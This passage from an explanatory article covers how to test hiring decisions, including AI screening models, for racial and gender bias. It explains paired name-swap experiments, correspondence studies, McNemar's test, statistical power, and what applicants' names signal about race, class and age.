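Taylor's test avoids the problem of simultaneous changes, but it still compares one period with another, and the topic, the competition and the audience can all change between them. Brandeis Marshall, a data ethics consultant, told Davis that unknown variables probably explain some of the increases. For example, taking part in a viral trend can attract attention by itself, and some users were posting for the first time in a long while. Gallop and Evans avoided this difficulty because everyone posted at once. However, the four people they compared had different audiences, and anything that set the two men apart from the two women could have produced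 the difference.

The timing of the switch matters too, because people tend to experiment when things are going badly. Cornish had spent months puzzling over her declining reach. An unusually bad week tends to be followed by a better one even if the user changes nothing, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a user gets 500, 1,000 or 1,500 impressions a week, each with equal probability. If she loses patience after a week of 500 and lists herself as a man, her impressions the following week will double on average, and triple one time in three, even if the switch has no effect.

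If 300 women switched after such a week, about 100 of them would see their impressions triple, and another 100 would see no change. The first group would have more reason to post about it. Some people did publish results showing a fall or no change, so the reporting on LinkedIn was not entirely one-sided, but nobody knows how many users tried the switch and said nothing.

Given these objections, the reported jumps would look much the same whether or not LinkedIn's feed treats women fairly. Some users recognized this. In *Manning up on LinkedIn*, Hite (2026) changed her listed gender and asked ChatGPT to make a post sound as if a man had written it, then compared it with a different post of her own. She asked whether she had enough data to draw a conclusion and answered "Nope". A more informative test would be to toss a coin every week to decide which gender to list, change nothing else, tell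 nobody, and publish all the figures after several months.

No outside researcher seems to have published a controlled test of gender in LinkedIn's feed. The closest work, *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, examined the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. It found demographic disparities among the early results and in how stable candidates' positions were from day to day. Recruiters are less likely to notice a candidate who drops out of the early results overnight. These disparities are a good reason to test the feed too, but they aren't evidence of how it treats posts.

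### A recruiter swaps twenty names

A recruiter with access to a screening model can run a much cleaner test than any of these users. She can submit each of 20 applications twice, once under a white name and once under a Black name, and change nothing else. A pair is split if one version gets an invitation and the other a rejection.

Suppose that 5.8% of pairs split and that two thirds of the splits favor the white name, rates that come from an audit of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. White names then win 3.9% of pairs outright and Black names 1.9%, so the callback gap is about two percentage points. The probability that all 20 pairs come out the same is

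0.942²⁰ ≈ 0.30.

The recruiter sees no difference in three tests out of ten. She would need 51 swaps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one split pair. Any split pair she does see has a one-in-three chance of favoring the Black name.

In tests of 20 swaps, white names come out ahead about 42% of the time and Black names about 17%. In another 10% of tests, splits occur in both directions and cancel out. A model with as many splits but no overall preference would put white names ahead 29% of the time. If the recruiter first thought she was equally likely to be using either model, seeing white names ahead should raise her estimate that it is the biased one from 50% to only about 59%.

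Her test isn't affected by confounding or by recovery from a bad week, but it is too small. Some of the splits it counts may also come from random sampling rather than from the names. Submitting some applications twice under the same name would show how often this happens.

### What groups of users can add

Fifty recruiters who use the same system could combine their results. If each swapped names on 20 different applications, they would have 1,000 pairs and could expect about 58 splits, roughly 39 favoring white names and 19 favoring Black names. A model with no overall preference would produce a division at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 1% of the time.

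This works only if everyone reports. Under the model with no preference, 14 or 15 of the 50 recruiters would still see white names ahead. If only they posted their results, a reader would find more than a dozen independent tests that all seemed to confirm the same bias. The LinkedIn users shared a hashtag, #WearthePants, but had no common procedure and no list of everyone who took part. A group needs both to estimate a gap, and its members have to agree beforehand on what to change and for how long, then submit every result, including the unremarkable ones.

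Even before anyone has decided what to measure, groups of users can suggest what to test. Yee and colleagues took their research questions from users' complaints, including the concern about crops of women's bodies and the objection that people could not choose their own crop. Cooper posted as a white man and as a Black man after noticing that several white women had repeated Cornish's experiment without considering race.

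Penn State's Bias-a-Thon suggests a sensible division of labor, in which users submit suspicious outputs and researchers repeat the prompts. A complaint can be a good reason to run a test even if the user is wrong about the cause. The Twitter users were wrong about gender, but without their complaints the company probably would not have published a study of its cropping model.

### Who can run which test

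How good a test can be depends largely on what the tester can access. The table assumes no one has made a special arrangement to share data.

| Who | What they can use | Test they can run | What they are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own application and its result | Apply again under another name, or give her resume to a public chatbot | The employer's model, instructions and cutoff, and the other applicants |
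| Recruiter | Her own caseload, and sometimes a way to resubmit applications | A few dozen name swaps | Enough cases, and often the instructions and scores |
| Employer | Its past applications, the instructions and the cutoff | Replay thousands of its own applications with the names changed, and compare selection rates for real applicants | Other employers' results for comparison |
| Vendor | The system itself and its settings | Run the same test before a release and after every update | How each employer acts on the recommendations |
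| Outside researcher | Public models and invented applications | Thousands of swaps under instructions the researcher writes, or invented applications to real employers | The instructions and applicants of any particular employer |

A job applicant has the weakest options for making such comparisons. If she applies twice, she gets only one pair of results to compare, and the employer may reject the second application because it looks like a duplicate. She can repeat the comparison as often as she likes on a public chatbot, but the chatbot may not behave like the employer's system.

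The employer is best placed to learn how its own system treats its applicants. It can change only the names and keep the job, the instructions and the competing candidates the same. It has to change the names everywhere, since an email address or a file name can reveal the original. If the software keeps an old version of the model, the employer can also check decisions from before an update. A vendor has similar control over the system, but unless its clients share their records, it has to test on applications that may not resemble the ones they receive.

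Outside researchers can run large tests, but usually on a substitute for the system that interests them, unless the company gives them access. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes a project in which LinkedIn let auditors in the United States and Britain analyze 70 million feed ranking events. The auditors wrote their code using mock data, and LinkedIn ran the queries on its own servers. It returned answers protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's data. The auditors compared the industries represented in the feed with US employment figures. With data on members' gender, a similar arrangement could let outsiders check LinkedIn's denial without seeing anyone's records.

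A regulator can sometimes get a company's records whether or not the company wants to share them. Complaints from two couples led to an analysis of nearly 400,000 applications because New York's financial regulator supervises Goldman Sachs's bank and enforces fair lending law.

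## How a paired test works and how many pairs it needs

A recruiter who swaps names on 20 applications is running a small version of an experiment that social scientists have used on human employers for more than fifty years. When the applications are on paper or online, researchers call it a correspondence experiment. It has six steps:

1. The researchers choose a set of vacancies, such as the sales jobs in one newspaper.
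2. They write applications that suit these jobs and match one another in education, experience and skills.
3. They assign names at random, so that chance decides which applications carry a Black name and which a white one.
4. They send the applications.
5. They record which applications get a callback, meaning an invitation to an interview or a similar positive reply.
6. They compare the callback rates of the two groups.

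The steps are the same for a screening model, except that the vacancy is a job description in the prompt and the reply takes seconds. An auditor can also give the model two resumes that differ only in the name. Researchers testing employers send resumes that are comparable but not identical, because an employer would notice the same resume under two names.

### What random assignment adds to matching

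Suppose researchers write two resumes, A and B, that they consider equally good. Employers slightly prefer A, perhaps because of its layout, and call back 10% of the A resumes and 8% of the B resumes. If A always carries the white-sounding name, the experiment will show a callback gap of two percentage points even if no employer discriminates. Sending more copies would only make the false result look more certain.

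If a coin toss decides which resume gets the white name, resume A gets a Black name about as often as a white one, so its advantage averages out. The researchers don't need to know that employers prefer A, or why. Matching the resumes is still useful because it reduces the differences that randomization has to average out, so the experiment needs fewer applications.

### Why written applications replaced trained actors

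Many earlier experiments used in-person applicants instead of written applications. Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018) describe these in-person audits in *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*. Researchers hire actors from a majority and a minority group, match them on age, appearance and demeanor, give them equivalent credentials, and have them rehearse answers in mock interviews. The actors then apply for the same vacancies.

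Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, tabulated the results of three such audits in American cities, which recorded whether each tester got the job.

| City | Audits | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the white tester | Only the Black tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 197 | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 |
| Washington | 241 | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 |
| Denver | 145 | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 |

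Heckman saw only a slight preference for white testers in these figures, and noted that both testers got the same result in about 86% of the audits in Chicago and Denver. But that percentage is high mainly because in most audits neither tester got the job. In Washington, the results matched in 75% of audits, yet white testers got the job 36% of the time and Black testers 22%, a large difference.

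A more serious problem is that the results varied so much between pairs of testers. In Denver, one pair had five audits in which only one tester got the job, always the white tester, while another pair had ten, always the Black tester. If chance alone had distributed these 15 results between the two pairs, they would split this cleanly about once in 3,000 times. The results evidently depended on the individual testers, or the employers they happened to visit, as well as on race.

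*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) lists three weaknesses of using actors. Training cannot remove every difference between two people. The actors also know the purpose of the study and may behave accordingly. In one audit, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. Finally, actors are expensive, so a study can afford only a few pairs, and a single mismatched pair can drive the result. Resumes are cheap enough to send by the thousand, and using them means no actor's behavior can influence the employer.

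### The experiment in Boston and Chicago

Bertrand and Mullainathan, two economists, began with real resumes that people in Boston and Chicago had posted on job websites. They removed the names and contact details and sorted the resumes into a stronger and a weaker group. They added details such as computer skills, honors or a foreign language to some of the stronger ones. They then used the Boston resumes in Chicago and vice versa, replacing the schools and employers with local ones, so that the applications would not resemble those of actual job seekers.

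They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find first names that were much more common in one group than in the other. They also asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name, and dropped names that people did not clearly associate with one race. The applicants had names such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker, or Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. Each combination of race, sex, city and resume quality had its own telephone number, with a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the same race and sex.

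Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 job advertisements from the Sunday editions of *The Boston Globe* and *The Chicago Tribune*. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. The researchers usually faxed each employer two stronger and two weaker resumes, and randomly gave a Black name to one resume in each pair and a white name to the other. They sent 4,870 resumes, half with Black names and half with white names. Random assignment balanced the two groups as intended. The fictitious white applicants averaged 7.86 years of experience and the Black applicants 7.83, and 72% of each group had a college degree.

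| Resumes | Callbacks, white names | Callbacks, Black names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Chicago | 8.06% | 5.40% |
| Boston | 11.63% | 7.76% |
| Women's names | 9.89% | 6.63% |
| Men's names | 8.87% | 5.83% |
| Stronger resumes | 10.79% | 6.70% |
| Weaker resumes | 8.50% | 6.19% |

The callback gap was 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. Applicants with white names received 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black names. They had to answer about ten advertisements to get one callback, compared with 15 for applicants with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate by as much as about eight more years of experience.

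A stronger resume raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for white names but only 0.5 percentage points for Black names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Employers who described themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" did not treat Black applicants any better than other employers did.

The result is much less clear for any single employer. Of the 1,323 advertisements, 1,103 produced no callbacks. Employers favored the white names in 111 cases and the Black names in 46. Because the resumes for each job differed in more than the name, an employer who called back only one applicant may have been responding to one of the other differences.

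### Callbacks are not job offers

A correspondence experiment has to stop at the callback, because a fictitious applicant can't attend an interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan expected fewer interviews to mean fewer jobs, but they could not translate the gap in callbacks into a difference in hiring or pay.

Some of the in-person audits continued until the employer made an offer. Quillian and colleagues combined 12 such studies, covering more than 13,000 applications. In the published version of their analysis, *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination*, majority applicants received 53% more callbacks than comparable minority applicants but 145% more job offers. Dividing 2.45 by 1.53 suggests that among applicants who got a callback, majority applicants were roughly 60% more likely to get an offer.

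The result could have gone the other way, because the employers most inclined to discriminate should already have rejected minority applicants at the first stage, leaving less discrimination for the second. But race is more obvious in person than on a resume, and the interviewer may not be the person who chose the applicants. Quillian and colleagues found that discrimination after the interview was uncorrelated with discrimination before it, so a small callback gap in an employer's screening model doesn't show that its hiring is fair overall.

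They also explain why an earlier comparison found that discrimination declined during hiring. That comparison divided the number of cases of discrimination at each stage by the number of original applications. Suppose 100 pairs apply, 40 remain when it is time to submit resumes, and in 10 of those 40, only the majority applicant gets an interview. The earlier method would put discrimination at this stage at 10%, although it affected 25% of the remaining pairs.

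### When one group's quality is harder to guess

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more fundamental objection, which applies even if the resumes are perfectly matched. A resume doesn't tell an employer everything about an applicant, so the employer has to guess the rest. Employers may believe that Black and white applicants are equally good on average but that one group varies more. That belief can produce a callback gap even if employers apply the same standard to everyone.

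Suppose an employer adds a guess about the applicant's unseen qualities to the value of the resume, and calls back everyone whose total exceeds a threshold. The guesses average zero for both groups, but their standard deviation is 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. (Heckman illustrates the problem with the same spreads, which correspond to variances of 2.25 and 1.) If the researchers send resumes one unit below the threshold, an applicant needs a guess above +1 to get a callback. As a result, 25% of white applicants and 16% of Black applicants get callbacks, because extreme guesses are more common in the group with more spread.

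If the researchers send resumes one unit above the threshold, only a guess below −1 leads to a rejection, so 75% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants get a callback. The same employers would appear to discriminate against Black applicants in the first experiment and against white applicants in the second. Heckman therefore suggests that the disparities in the in-person audits could result from the quality level the researchers chose.

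Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, proposes a correction. He writes the two callback probabilities as

- White names: Φ((βX − c) / σ_w)
- Black names: Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ_b)

Here X is the quality of the resume, β is the weight employers give it, c is the threshold, σ_w and σ_b are the spreads of the guesses, and Φ is again the standard normal probability. Neumark wants to measure the discrimination γ, the amount employers add to or subtract from a Black applicant's value. If every resume has the same quality, the experiment yields only two callback rates, and many combinations of γ and unequal spread could explain them.

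Varying the quality of the resumes solves this problem, because a better resume has less effect on the callback rate of a group with more spread. In the example, raising the resumes from one unit below the threshold to half a unit below increases the callback rate from 25% to 37% for white names and from 16% to 31% for Black names. On the standard normal scale, these are increases of 0.33 and 0.50. The increase for Black names is 1.5 times as large, so the white spread must be 1.5 times the Black spread. Once the analyst adjusts for this difference in spread, both groups are equally far from the threshold, and γ is zero.

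This works only if β is the same for both groups. If employers give a Black applicant less credit for the same degree, a researcher using the method will mistake that for a difference in spread. The researcher can partly check the assumption by varying several qualifications, since each should imply the same ratio of spreads if the assumption holds.

The correction can be applied to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because the study used both stronger and weaker resumes. Qualifications mattered less for Black names, so Neumark's method implies more spread among Black applicants, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.37 in his main estimates. At callback rates below 10%, more spread is an advantage, so the original gap would understate discrimination. Removing that advantage widens the gap from about three percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6.

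These estimates are much less precise than the original one, with standard errors of about four points, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 before. None of the spread ratios differs significantly from 1. It is also plausible that employers discounted the qualifications of Black applicants, which would itself be discrimination.

The correction can also weaken the original finding. In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich applied it to the ten experiments they could find with suitable data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the six labor market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some of these changes may reflect less precise estimates rather than an absence of discrimination, but they are a reason to be careful with experiments that use resumes of only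 one quality.

Neumark regards a gap that comes only from unequal spread as an artifact of the experiment, because real applicants vary in quality much more than the fictitious ones. But an applicant whose resume is at the tested level would still have received a different decision under another name, which is discrimination in the sense of Y(w) ≠ Y(b), whatever the employer's reason. The criticism is more convincing as a warning that the gap may differ for stronger or weaker applicants. An auditor of a screening model can check for this by testing applications at several quality levels.

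### Split pairs and McNemar's test

In a split pair, only one of the two names gets a callback. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the white name gets one, *c* the number in which only the Black name does, and *n* the total number of pairs, split or not. The callback gap is (*b* − *c*)/*n*.

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo with 24,024 pairs. The model accepted only the white name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443. The other 22,628 pairs had the same outcome under both names. The callback gap is therefore

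(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If the model has no overall preference, a split pair is equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss. Of 1,396 splits, we would expect 698 to favor the white name, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or about 18.7. The actual number is 255 higher, which is more than 13 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of this distance, and simplifies to

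χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 510² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

A value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level, which means a model with no preference would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A value of 186 is too large to credibly attribute to chance.

Gao and colleagues use a version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between *b* and *c* before squaring it. The correction lowers the result only to 185.6, but it can change the conclusion of a small test. If nine pairs split one way and two split the other, the statistic is 4.5 without the correction and 3.3 with it, so only the uncorrected result is significant.

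Pairs with the same outcome don't enter McNemar's statistic, but they affect the size of the gap. If the same 953 and 443 splits had come from 240,000 pairs, χ² would still be 186, but the gap would be only 0.2 percentage points. An audit should therefore report the gap as well as the test result.

### How many pairs are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. To calculate how many applications this takes, we need the standard error, which measures how far an estimated gap typically falls from the true one by chance.

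An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would miss significance. For 80% of them to reach it, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total. The test therefore needs enough applications to make the standard error no larger than the gap divided by 2.8.

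Suppose first that the applications are not paired, and that the true callback rates are 10% and 8%. With *n* applications in each group, the squared standard error is (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / *n*. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.8² × (0.090 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 applications per group.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had 2,435 résumés in each group, more than twice as many as they needed to detect a gap as large as the one they found. If the true callback rates had been 10% and 8%, an experiment of that size would have missed the difference almost one time in three.

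For paired applications, the calculation depends on how often pairs split. Score each pair as +1 if only the white name succeeds, −1 if only the Black name does, and 0 if both have the same outcome. If *s* is the share of pairs that split and *d* is the gap, these scores have a variance of *s* − *d*². The number of pairs for 80% power is then

*n* = 2.8² × (*s* − *d*²) / *d*².

The manual page for *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics program Stata, has a slightly more exact formula that gives nearly the same numbers.

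| Gap | Pairs that split | Needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (10% and 8%), unpaired | – | about 3,200 applications per group |
| 2.1 points | 5.8% | about 1,000 pairs |
| 0.67 points | 2.3% | about 4,000 pairs |

The two paired examples correspond to GPT-3.5-turbo and Google's Gemma-4-31B, which had 193 splits in favor of white names and 354 in favor of Black names. Gemma's gap is about a third of GPT-3.5-turbo's. Detecting it would take almost ten times as many pairs if both models' decisions split equally often, but Gemma's split less often, so four times as many are enough.

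Pairing saves applications only if the two outcomes in a pair tend to agree. With callback rates of 10% and 8%, as before, 16.4% of pairs would split if the outcomes were unrelated, and the test would need about 3,200 pairs, no fewer than without pairing. If 6% split, it would need fewer than 1,200. In the best case, only 2% would split, all favoring the same group, and 400 pairs would be enough.

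Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, warn that researchers rarely know these shares in advance. An auditor with access to a model can estimate them from a few hundred trial pairs. Random variation in the model's answers adds splits in both directions, so the test needs more pairs. If it raised the share of splits from 5.8% to 10% without changing the 2.1-point gap, the test would need almost 1,800 pairs instead of 1,000.

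A test with too few pairs can miss a real gap, or exaggerate it when it does find one. With 200 pairs, a test has only about a 23% chance of detecting GPT-3.5-turbo's gap. The measured gap would have to be about 3.3 points or more to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would probably overstate the true gap by at least half.

A small test that finds no significant difference may have missed a substantial gap. Among women's applications for sales jobs, Bertrand and Mullainathan found callback rates of 8.4% for white names and 6.8% for Black names, which was not a statistically significant difference. This group contained only about 500 resumes of each kind, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favor of Black names to 4.8 points in favor of white names. The true gap in this group could have been zero or as large as the study's overall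 gap.

### Several pairs from the same vacancy

These calculations assume that each pair provides independent evidence. Gao and colleagues created four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings. If a model favors white names for some jobs but not for others, four pairs from one posting provide less evidence than four pairs from different postings.

The loss depends on how similar the results from one posting are. If the scores of pairs from the same posting have a correlation of ρ, then *m* of those pairs give as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent pairs. Four pairs, for example, count as about three independent pairs when ρ is 0.1 and as only one when ρ is 1.

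The only similarity between pairs that matters here is similarity in the difference between names. A posting with strict requirements lowers the chances of both applications in a pair, and this effect cancels out when we compare them. It cancels less completely when an experiment sends different resumes to the same employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that their result remained significant when they allowed for correlated callbacks from the same employer, or for applicants with the same first name.

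To allow for clustering, Gao and colleagues resampled their data 2,000 times, drawing whole postings so that each posting's four pairs stayed together, and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval, so clustering made little difference here. An auditor who doesn't know in advance whether clustering will matter should add new postings before adding more pairs to existing ones.

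### Several tests at once

Testing many models or groups increases the risk of a false alarm. If 14 models had no preference and an auditor tested each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 14 models, this gives 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no preference. In Gao and colleagues' results, the p-values were 0.041 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.019 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Both are below 0.05 but above 0.0036, so neither is significant after the correction. The two models may still have a preference, but the evidence is too weak to show it when 14 models were tested.

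A stricter threshold also requires more pairs. At a threshold of 0.0036, an estimate has to be about 2.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so a test needs about 1.8 times as many pairs for the same power. Detecting a gap of 0.67 points then takes more than 7,000 pairs instead of 4,000.

The correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including tests that found nothing for other groups, prompts and job types. When a regulator tests hundreds of employers, Bonferroni may be too strict, because it is designed to prevent even one false alarm. Kline and Walters focus instead on the false discovery rate, the share of findings of discrimination that are wrong.

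## What a name tells the reader

A paired test with enough pairs can show that changing the names changed the decisions. To conclude that race caused the change, we also need to know what readers infer from the names. Someone who sees "Lakisha" on a resume may infer that the applicant is Black, that she grew up poor, or both.

### How researchers choose names

Researchers often start with birth records, which show how common a name is in each group. The economists Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used the records of children born in California from 1961 to 2000 to calculate a Black name index:

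BNI = 100 × P(name | Black) / (P(name | Black) + P(name | white))

Here P(name | Black) is the share of Black children who received the name in a given year. A name that only Black children receive scores 100, a name equally common in both groups scores 50, and a name four times as common among Black children scores 80. Of 405 children called DeShawn, 403 were Black, compared with 6 of 2,328 called Molly.

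Most people with a high-scoring name can still be white. If one child in ten is Black and the rest are white, more than two thirds of the children with a name that scores 80 are white.

Readers may also not recognize a name as distinctive even when it is distinctive in the records. Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped the names Maurice and Jerome for this reason after their survey in Chicago.

*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) reviewed 89 correspondence experiments that used names to signal race. Fewer than one in five tested how people perceived the names, and more than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a popular published list.

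Gaddis then asked 7,881 Americans which race they associated with various names. When the last name was typically Black, more than 95% recognized Jamal and Tanisha as Black names, but fewer than 65% recognized Bria and Jasmine. Across all the Black first names, the recognition rate was 82.5% with a Black last name and 66.5% with a white one. In an earlier experiment, the Black applicants had first names such as Chloe and Ryan, and only their last names, Washington and Jefferson, signaled race. That experiment found no discrimination, and Gaddis suggests its choice of names may have affected the result.

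Researchers can now also choose names from tested lists. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names. It also rates 336 of the first names on 26 social and personal characteristics, and these ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender.

### What else a name can signal

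Two names can be equally associated with Black families but with different social classes. In New York birth records, about 92% of the children named DaQuan and 92% of those named Jabari had Black mothers. But 57% of the mothers who chose Jabari had at least some college education, compared with 13% of those who chose DaQuan.

People recognize race most easily in names that also suggest a lower social class, which makes it hard to signal race clearly without also signaling class. Gaddis's respondents recognized Black names chosen by the least educated quarter of mothers 92% of the time, but those chosen by the most educated only 60% of the time.

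Suppose employers call back 10% of the applicants they take to be white and 6% of those they take to be Black, and that they assume an applicant is white when they don't recognize the name as Black. The more recognizable names would then produce a callback gap of 3.7 percentage points and the less recognizable ones a gap of 2.4. A researcher might conclude that class explained the difference between the two gaps, although these employers respond only to race. A test with the less recognizable names would also need more than twice as many applications to detect the gap.

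People also use class to guess race. In *What Race Is Lacey?* (Barlow and Lahey, 2018), student volunteers were four times as likely to call a white name Black when they thought the mother was uneducated as when they thought she was highly educated.

The most extensive evidence on class comes from *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022), which reports five surveys with 11,530 respondents. On average, respondents expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one survey that stated the person's education, respondents still assigned Black names to a lower class than white names when both people had a high school diploma or a state university degree. An Ivy League degree narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it. However,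 the survey asked respondents to think about class, and a recruiter reading a resume may not do so.

Names can also signal age. The researcher Sasha Shen Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most do so strongly, and that people are much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white. A test that compares Deborah with Janae may therefore partly measure age discrimination. Researchers can't reliably correct for this with birth records, because the age people associate with a name often differs from the average age of the people who have it.

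Other names may suggest a religion or a country of birth. A reader may assume that Hakim is Muslim, or that Thanh was born abroad and needs a work permit.

### Is it race or class?

Fryer and Levitt suggest that even employers who don't dislike Black people could use names to guess an applicant's background. They compared Black women of the same age and education who lived in the same zip code. Women with names that no white people had were 10 percentage points more likely to have been born to a teenage mother than women with names equally common among Black and white people. A resume doesn't show the age of an applicant's mother, so the name adds information that an employer might consider relevant.

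"The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names" found that, after adjusting for the circumstances of a woman's birth, a distinctively Black name had little or no effect on her later life. This is consistent with the callback experiments, because the study relied on birth certificates, which don't record job applications or wages, and a name probably matters much less after an employer has met the applicant.

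Bertrand and Mullainathan tested the class explanation. For each name, they calculated the share of Massachusetts babies with that name whose mothers had finished high school, then compared it with the name's callback rate.

| Group | Mothers who finished high school, names in the experiment | Mothers who finished high school, all babies in the group | Correlation with callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
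| White women | 91.7% | 83.9% | −0.32 |
| Black women | 61.0% | 70.2% | −0.38 |
| White men | 91.7% | 83.5% | −0.03 |
| Black men | 66.7% | 68.9% | −0.60 |

Names from better-educated families tended to receive fewer callbacks in all four groups, although none of the correlations is statistically significant. If employers were responding to class, those names should have received more.

The test is weak because each group had only nine names and each man's name appeared on only about 70 resumes. The two sets of names also don't overlap in class, as measured by mothers' education. Even for Carrie, the white name with the least educated mothers, 81% of mothers had finished high school, compared with 77% for Rasheed, the Black name with the most educated mothers.

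Religion may also have affected the correlations. Among the Black names, Aisha for women and Rasheed for men belonged to people with the best-educated mothers, yet resumes with these two names received the fewest callbacks. Both names are common among Muslims, and much of the experiment ran in the months after September 11, 2001. Each name appeared on so few resumes that the low callback rates could also be due to chance.

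*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) grades individual employers using an experiment that sent about 84,000 applications to large American companies under 76 first names. Companies contacted applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names.

Contact rates differ between names partly by chance, so Kline and colleagues subtracted the variance that chance would produce. The remaining standard deviation was 1.0 percentage point across the 76 names and 1.1 points across the four combinations of race and sex. The second figure exceeds the first only because both are estimates, but together they suggest that race and sex explain nearly all the variation. Race accounted for most of it. When the researchers ranked the names by contact rate, 30 of the top 38 were white names, while half were men's names.

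This result doesn't rule out small differences in contact rate between names of the same race and sex. Each name appeared on about 1,100 applications, so chance typically moves its contact rate by about 1.3 percentage points. If the true rates within a group had a standard deviation of one point, a test on all 76 names would detect the variation about nine times in ten. If the standard deviation were half a point, the test would miss it more than three times in four.

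Even so, the result is strong evidence against one version of the class explanation, in which employers infer class from the particular name. Kline and colleagues note that, in surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, perceived class varied about as much among names of the same race as between races. If these perceptions had caused the contact gap, contact rates should also have differed about as much among names of the same race as between races, and the experiment would probably have detected those differences.

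Two other findings support the same conclusion. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* reports that, in the same experiment, listing an associate degree made no statistically significant difference to contact rates. Employers who barely respond to a degree seem unlikely to respond strongly to what a first name suggests about an applicant's mother. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that an address in a better neighborhood raised callbacks but helped Black applicants no more than white ones. If Black names mainly signaled poverty, a good address should have helped Black applicants more.

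In another version, employers infer race from the name and then assume that Black applicants come from poorer families. Employers would then penalize all recognizably Black names about equally. Kline and colleagues found this pattern, but it can't distinguish this assumption from simple dislike. Crabtree and colleagues point out that such assumptions may be part of how racial discrimination works. If so, adjusting for perceived class would remove some of the effect that researchers want to measure.

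Neither version gives an employer an easy legal defense. An employer who assumes that an applicant is poor because she is Black is still treating her differently because of her race. The law is less clear if the employer reacts only to class and would treat a white applicant with a lower-class name the same way. Fryer and Levitt, who are not lawyers, think that hiring by name would probably be unlawful even if names predicted productivity. They rely on *Griggs v. Duke Power*, under which an employer can still defend a job-related rule.

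### When the reader is a model

A model learns its associations with names from text, so a survey of people can't establish what a model associates with a name. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models with names from Elder and Hayes's database. They acknowledge that they did not check how well the models recognized the names, and that weak recognition could have reduced the differences they measured. An auditor can ask the model in a separate request which group it associates with each name. The answers would show whether the model can make the association, but even a model that can may not do so when screening a resume.

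An audit that uses only well-known names leaves out applicants with rare ones. Fryer and Levitt found that nearly 30% of Black girls in California received a name that no other child born there that year had, compared with about 5% of white girls.

Models also process rare names differently from common ones. A model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary, so it may keep a common name such as Emily as a single token but split a rare name into several pieces that also occur in unrelated words. If a test compares common white names with rare Black ones, the model may be responding to race or to rarity. Including common and rare names in both groups would help separate the two.

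Suppose a model accepts applicants with very rare names two percentage points less often, whatever their race. If 30% of Black women and 5% of white women have such names, the average gap in acceptance rates between the two groups would be half a point, but a paired test that used only familiar names would miss it.

Rare names can also distort comparisons of real applicants if an employer uses software to guess their demographic groups from their names. *What's in a Name?* warns that such software makes more errors for some groups than for others. For example, the software assigns the wrong gender to Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean people more often than to Indian or Japanese people.

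Many audits also use few names. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 full names, five for each combination of race and gender. Their analysis accounted for differences between names, and they checked whether leaving out any one name changed the results, but they say the small number limits what they can conclude about individual names.

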